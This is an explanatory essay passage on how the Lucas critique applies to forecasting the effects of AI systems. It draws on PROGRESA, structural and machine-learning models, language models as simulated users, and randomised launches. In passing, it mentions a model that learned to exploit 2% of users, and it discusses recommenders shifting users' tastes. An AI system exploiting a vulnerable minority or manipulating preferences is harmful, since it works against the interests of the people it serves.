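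ACCESS Magazine adds that few later forecasts for railways in other cities came close to the actual number of passengers, although McFadden's models were available to everyone. The models may not be to blame, since the forecasters may not have used them and may have wanted high numbers. McFadden came to think that forecasters could do much better with new products by asking people detailed questions about hypothetical choices. A company planning a voice assistant could ask such questions before launch to help find out whether speaking aloud in an office has a drawback that typing doesn't.

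### A school subsidy in Mexico

Mexico's PROGRESA programme gave economists a cleaner test. It paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly, with larger payments for older children. Payments, including some aid for nutrition, averaged about $55 a month per family, roughly a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to wait.

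Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted their model only to families who had received no payments, either because their village was still waiting or because the payments hadn't started. They inferred the effect of a payment from children's wages. Suppose a child could earn 300 pesos a month. Sending the child to school then costs the family 300 pesos in lost wages, and a payment of 100 pesos lowers that cost to 200. The choices of families whose children could earn only 200 pesos therefore roughly predict how this family would respond to the payment. Marschak's argument about an untried tax uses the same reasoning, but with a price instead of a wage.

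Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, reports that the published version's predictions were within two percentage points of actual attendance in the experiment for most groups of children. The model did worst on boys and girls aged 13 or over who had finished primary school but fallen behind, with errors of about eight points. Attendance was easier to predict for children aged 6 to 11, because most of them attend school anyway, so the older groups were a harder test.

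Todd and Wolpin could also use the model to study schemes that the experiment alone couldn't evaluate because it hadn't included them, such as doubling the payments or replacing them with a bonus for finishing junior secondary school. They also describe two earlier tests of structural models. In one, a model predicted how many workers at a firm would accept a bonus to retire early, and did better than a simple fitted relation. In the other, a structural model was better at forecasting white-collar employment and worse at forecasting blue-collar employment.

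Todd and Wolpin's model forecast school attendance under PROGRESA well, but it assumed that a payment for attending school has the same effect as an equal cut in the wage a child could earn. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, dropped this assumption by including families who had received the payments, and found that the payments had a much stronger effect on enrolment than an equal cut in wages. A developer who used Todd and Wolpin's model to compare a school subsidy with a tax on child labour could therefore have been badly misled.

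### Machine learning on the same data

Chen gave the same task to five standard machine learning methods, none of which contains a theory of how families decide. All five predicted attendance one period ahead with a smaller average error than the structural model. Their largest error for any group was 6.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model, although most did worse on the groups of intermediate difficulty. Chen concludes that the new policy did very little to undermine the predictive models.

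The result reversed when Chen simulated families over many years from the time of marriage. The structural model was off by at most 10 percentage points for every group, while some of the machine learning models were off by as much as 30. A long simulation has to predict income, births and failed school years as well as attendance, and errors in one lead to errors in the others. In the training data, 13% of households had a pregnancy, so a model that never predicts one is right 87% of the time but would be useless for simulating how a family grows.

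Both results seem plausible. The payments changed the balance between school and work, which already varied between families, so the old data contained relevant examples. Chen treats the payments as part of household income, which assumes that the new policy resembles other changes in income. Similarly, a company might predict next week's clicks without a theory of why people click, but still need one to predict the effects of five years with a new feed.

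### Learned models under new rules

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) benchmarks learned models in simulated economies, where the true response to a new rule is known. On ordinary data from the original economy, the models typically erred by 0.004 to 0.08 standard deviations. After very large shocks of a kind absent from their training data, the most flexible models' errors reached 3 to 4 standard deviations.

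The same types of model were then trained on no more data than before, but this time the structural models had generated the data under many different rules and shocks. Errors under changed policy rules fell by a factor of 10 to 280 in economies where the new rule led to conditions that the original data hadn't covered. The improvement was smaller where the new rule kept the economy within its usual range.

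This is good evidence that a learned model needs examples collected under more than one rule, but it doesn't show that structural models describe real people well, because the benchmark also used them to decide which answers were correct. The benchmark also assumes that tastes stay the same when policy changes. A structural model of users that left out preference shifts could generate any amount of training data, and all of it would contain the same mistake.

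The gain came mainly from the variety of the data. Adding simple theoretical constraints to the learned models didn't close the gap, and neither did a simplified version of the true structural model. A platform that has tried several ranking rules may therefore get some of the benefit without a theory, though only for rules similar to those it has tried.

### Estimating only what the decision needs

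Marschak also pointed out that someone choosing a policy may not need a full structural model. They can work out which quantities the decision depends on and estimate only those, an approach Heckman calls Marschak's maxim.

In the example of the long answers, readers preferred the longer answer by 1 point. Either they valued accuracy at 4 points per unit and thought the longer answer 0.25 units more accurate, or they valued it at 2 points per unit and thought the longer answer 0.5 units more accurate. Suppose a developer expects AI-written padding to halve the accuracy that readers infer from length. The gap becomes 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 in the first case and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 in the second. About 62% of readers will choose the longer answer either way, so the developer can skip the work of finding out which case is true. To predict the effect of publishing checked accuracy ratings, however, the developer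 would have to do that work.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* applies similar reasoning to interest rates. A central bank choosing a path for its rate has to know how the economy responds to its own decisions, but it doesn't have to separate all the other shocks from one another. The paper also describes recent methods that predict a new rule's effects from measured responses to several distinct kinds of policy news, including announcements about future rates. These methods work in a large class of models, and economists don't need to know every detail of the model to use them.

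A platform could collect similar evidence by introducing some changes to its ranking without warning, announcing others a month ahead, and measuring how people respond to each. The difference would show how much people adjust because of what they expect, which fitted relations usually leave out.

The maxim has a weakness when a system can change tastes. The developer has to know in advance which quantities matter, but a decision can change a quantity that seemed irrelevant to it. A company that measures only whether a new feed increases viewing has followed the maxim if viewing is all it cares about. If it also cares whether users will later regret the time they spent, it has to measure regret separately.

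### Changes small enough to ignore

Another reply to Lucas is that relations fitted under an old rule still work after a change too modest to alter people's behaviour much. Lubik and Surico attribute this argument to a 2003 paper by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha.

Whether people notice a change in policy depends on both the size of the surprises and how long they continue. Suppose a central bank's interest rate typically differs from what people expect by 0.25 percentage points, up or down at random. One such surprise is unremarkable. Over eight quarters, random surprises would typically add up to about 0.7 points. Eight upward surprises of 0.25 points in a row would add up to 2 points, nearly three times as much, and people would probably conclude that the rule had changed. In its application to 2006 and 2007, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* recommends paths for US interest rates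 that would require large surprises in consecutive periods, and it acknowledges that this makes its assumption less credible.

Some uses of AI seem modest in this sense. If a video platform changes the order of a few recommendations for 1% of its users for a week, hardly anyone will notice, and video makers have no reason to adjust. Old data should predict the result fairly well. If the platform makes the same change for every user, it is no longer modest once video makers learn which kinds of videos now rank higher. The spread of AI assistants isn't modest, since the share of Kirk and colleagues' panel who used one daily rose from 5% to 32% in two years.

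Leeper and Zha's argument also covers only the changes Lucas had in mind, where people respond because they have noticed something about the rule. Tastes can change without anyone noticing. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, one political video barely changes a user, but 20 can make politics the user's main interest. A company that approves each small change because users don't react to it may miss the combined effect. It would do better to set a limit on the combined effect of all its changes over a year, and to measure that effect by comparing users with people who didn't receive the changes.

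### Language models as simulated people

Companies could also test a new system on simulated people before releasing it. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposes using language models for this. A researcher tells the model what sort of person to be, describes a situation and records the answer. The experiments take minutes and cost very little.

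In one experiment, Horton and colleagues asked a language model to judge a shop that raised the price of a snow shovel after a snowstorm. About 82% of people in the original 1986 study had called an increase from $15 to $20 unfair. Horton and colleagues varied the new price from $16 to $100 and had the model answer as people with political views ranging from socialist to libertarian. The simulated people generally judged larger increases less fair, and those with right-wing views were more tolerant. The pattern was similar in ten other languages and with other products.

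Such simulations might be less vulnerable to the Lucas critique. A relation fitted to past behaviour can only extrapolate from it, whereas a language model can reason about an unfamiliar setting. If a platform announces that likes no longer affect its recommendations, a simulated user can work out that there is less point in pressing the like button.

This is an advantage for predicting how people respond to new incentives and information, but less so for predicting their tastes. The model learned what people want from text they wrote under past conditions, so a simulated user's liking for long answers or angry posts dates from when that text was written. Developers also train most such models on human ratings, which may give the simulated people some of an assistant's habits. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may also include the original studies, in which case a good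 match with their results comes partly from memory. They conclude that researchers still have to confirm the results with real people.

The simulated people were also too alike. In about half of the combinations of price and political view, all 100 gave the same answer. A developer who cares about a minority of users, such as the 2% whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit, might not find them in a simulation.

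Kirk and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in PRISM-X by having GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants and repeat the whole experiment. The simulation recovered the average ranking of the four versions of the assistant, but it picked a person's actual favourite only 32% to 40% of the time, while people agreed with their own earlier choices 69% of the time. The simulated users also talked about different subjects than the real participants and were more influenced by an answer's position on the screen.

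A simulation can get the averages right while predicting individuals poorly. A program that picked favourites at random, in the same proportions as the real participants did after one reply, would reproduce the averages but match individuals only about 26% of the time. GPT-4o did somewhat better, but was much closer to 26% than to 69%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so simulations may now be more accurate. More important for the Lucas critique, Kirk and colleagues tested whether simulated users chose like real ones in the same experiment, not whether the simulated users would change like real ones under a new rule. A company could test this by using simulated users to predict how people will respond to a new feature, recording the predictions before release and comparing them with what happens, as McFadden did with BART. The feature would have to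 be one that the language model can't have read about.

Until then, simulations seem most useful for finding problems cheaply. If simulated users quickly discover how to game a new rating button, real users may well do the same. But simulated users all seeming satisfied after a simulated year is very little evidence that real people's tastes would stay the same.

### Modelling how tastes change

If a recommender changes what people want, a structural model can include a rule for how this happens. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the number η sets how far each recommendation shifts a user's tastes. The tastes change, but η is supposed to stay the same, so it plays the role of Lucas's β.

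The developer has to estimate η from people who used earlier recommenders. Suppose η was 0.1 for them, so that 20 political videos would move a user's affinity for politics from 0.50 to 0.97. People then become warier as they learn that feeds can shape their interests, and η falls to 0.05. The same 20 videos would now move the affinity only to 0.84. The developer could model how experience changes η, but the parameters of that model would also have to be estimated from data collected under earlier conditions.

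This is a regress, because every rule for how something changes contains numbers that could also change. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez took the first step when they let structural parameters drift. The drift has to follow some rule so that people in their model can form expectations about it, and that rule might also change under a new policy.

Such models are still useful despite the regress. In the example, a developer who assumed fixed tastes would predict an affinity of 0.50, which is 0.34 too low, while one who used the outdated η would predict 0.97, which is only 0.13 too high. Haavelmo had already argued that autonomy is a matter of degree, so a model only has to go deep enough to hold after the change in question. If η changes slowly, the developer can predict the effects of a new feed next year fairly well.

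Evidence gets scarcer at each step. A platform may record a billion clicks under one ranking rule, enough to estimate what people click under that rule. But if everyone had the same rule, those clicks are only a single trial of how the rule affects tastes. To learn how that effect depends on people's earlier experience, the platform would need to try several rules on people with different histories. The developer could also make η depend on so many things that the model would fit any outcome, a problem that Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes also had.

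### What randomised and staged launches can add

Randomised launches supply some of this evidence, because the company varies the rule. It could randomly give new users one of three feeds that recommend political videos at low, medium and high rates. After six months, it could fit a model of changing tastes to the low and medium groups and predict the results for the high group before looking at them. Todd and Wolpin tested their model in much the same way. If the prediction failed, the company would know not to rely on the model for any stronger change than it had already tried.

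Some people would have to receive the high-rate feed, which may be unacceptable if the company suspects that it does harm. In that case, the company can test its model only on milder versions, and will know least about the effects of high-rate feeds, which it most needs to predict.

The experiment can also improve the model. Attanasio and colleagues could learn that a payment has a stronger effect than a lower wage only by using data from families who received payments. Similarly, a company might assume that a recommendation from an assistant influences people as much as the same recommendation in a feed. The company could estimate each effect separately by randomly assigning whether the assistant or the feed delivers the recommendation.

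PROGRESA shows how an organisation can do this as part of an ordinary launch. The Mexican government couldn't start everywhere at once, so it randomised which villages in the evaluation went first, and the rest joined about 19 months later. Because the government assigned whole villages, Attanasio and colleagues could detect an effect that spread beyond the families who were paid. With more children in school, fewer were available for work, so children's wages rose, which made work more attractive and weakened the programme's effect. A comparison of families within the same village would have missed this, since the higher wages affected everyone there. A company that launched an assistant school by school could look for similar effects, such as teachers setting different homework or friends talking to each other less.

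People who know they will get access later may change before they get it. Todd and Wolpin assumed that families in the waiting villages didn't expect payments, because officials had taken care not to tell them. To check this, they compared how well the model fitted those families before and after payments began elsewhere, and found little difference. Users waiting for a widely advertised assistant would expect it, and might put off learning a skill they thought it would make unnecessary.

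Even a perfect trial measures people with a particular history. Someone who first uses an assistant in 2026 may respond differently from someone in 2030 who grew up with one. Companies could repeat the same randomised comparison with each major release and measure the size of the effect each time. If the effect stays about the same over several releases, they have some reason to treat it as structural. If it keeps changing, they will at least learn how quickly their estimates go out of date.
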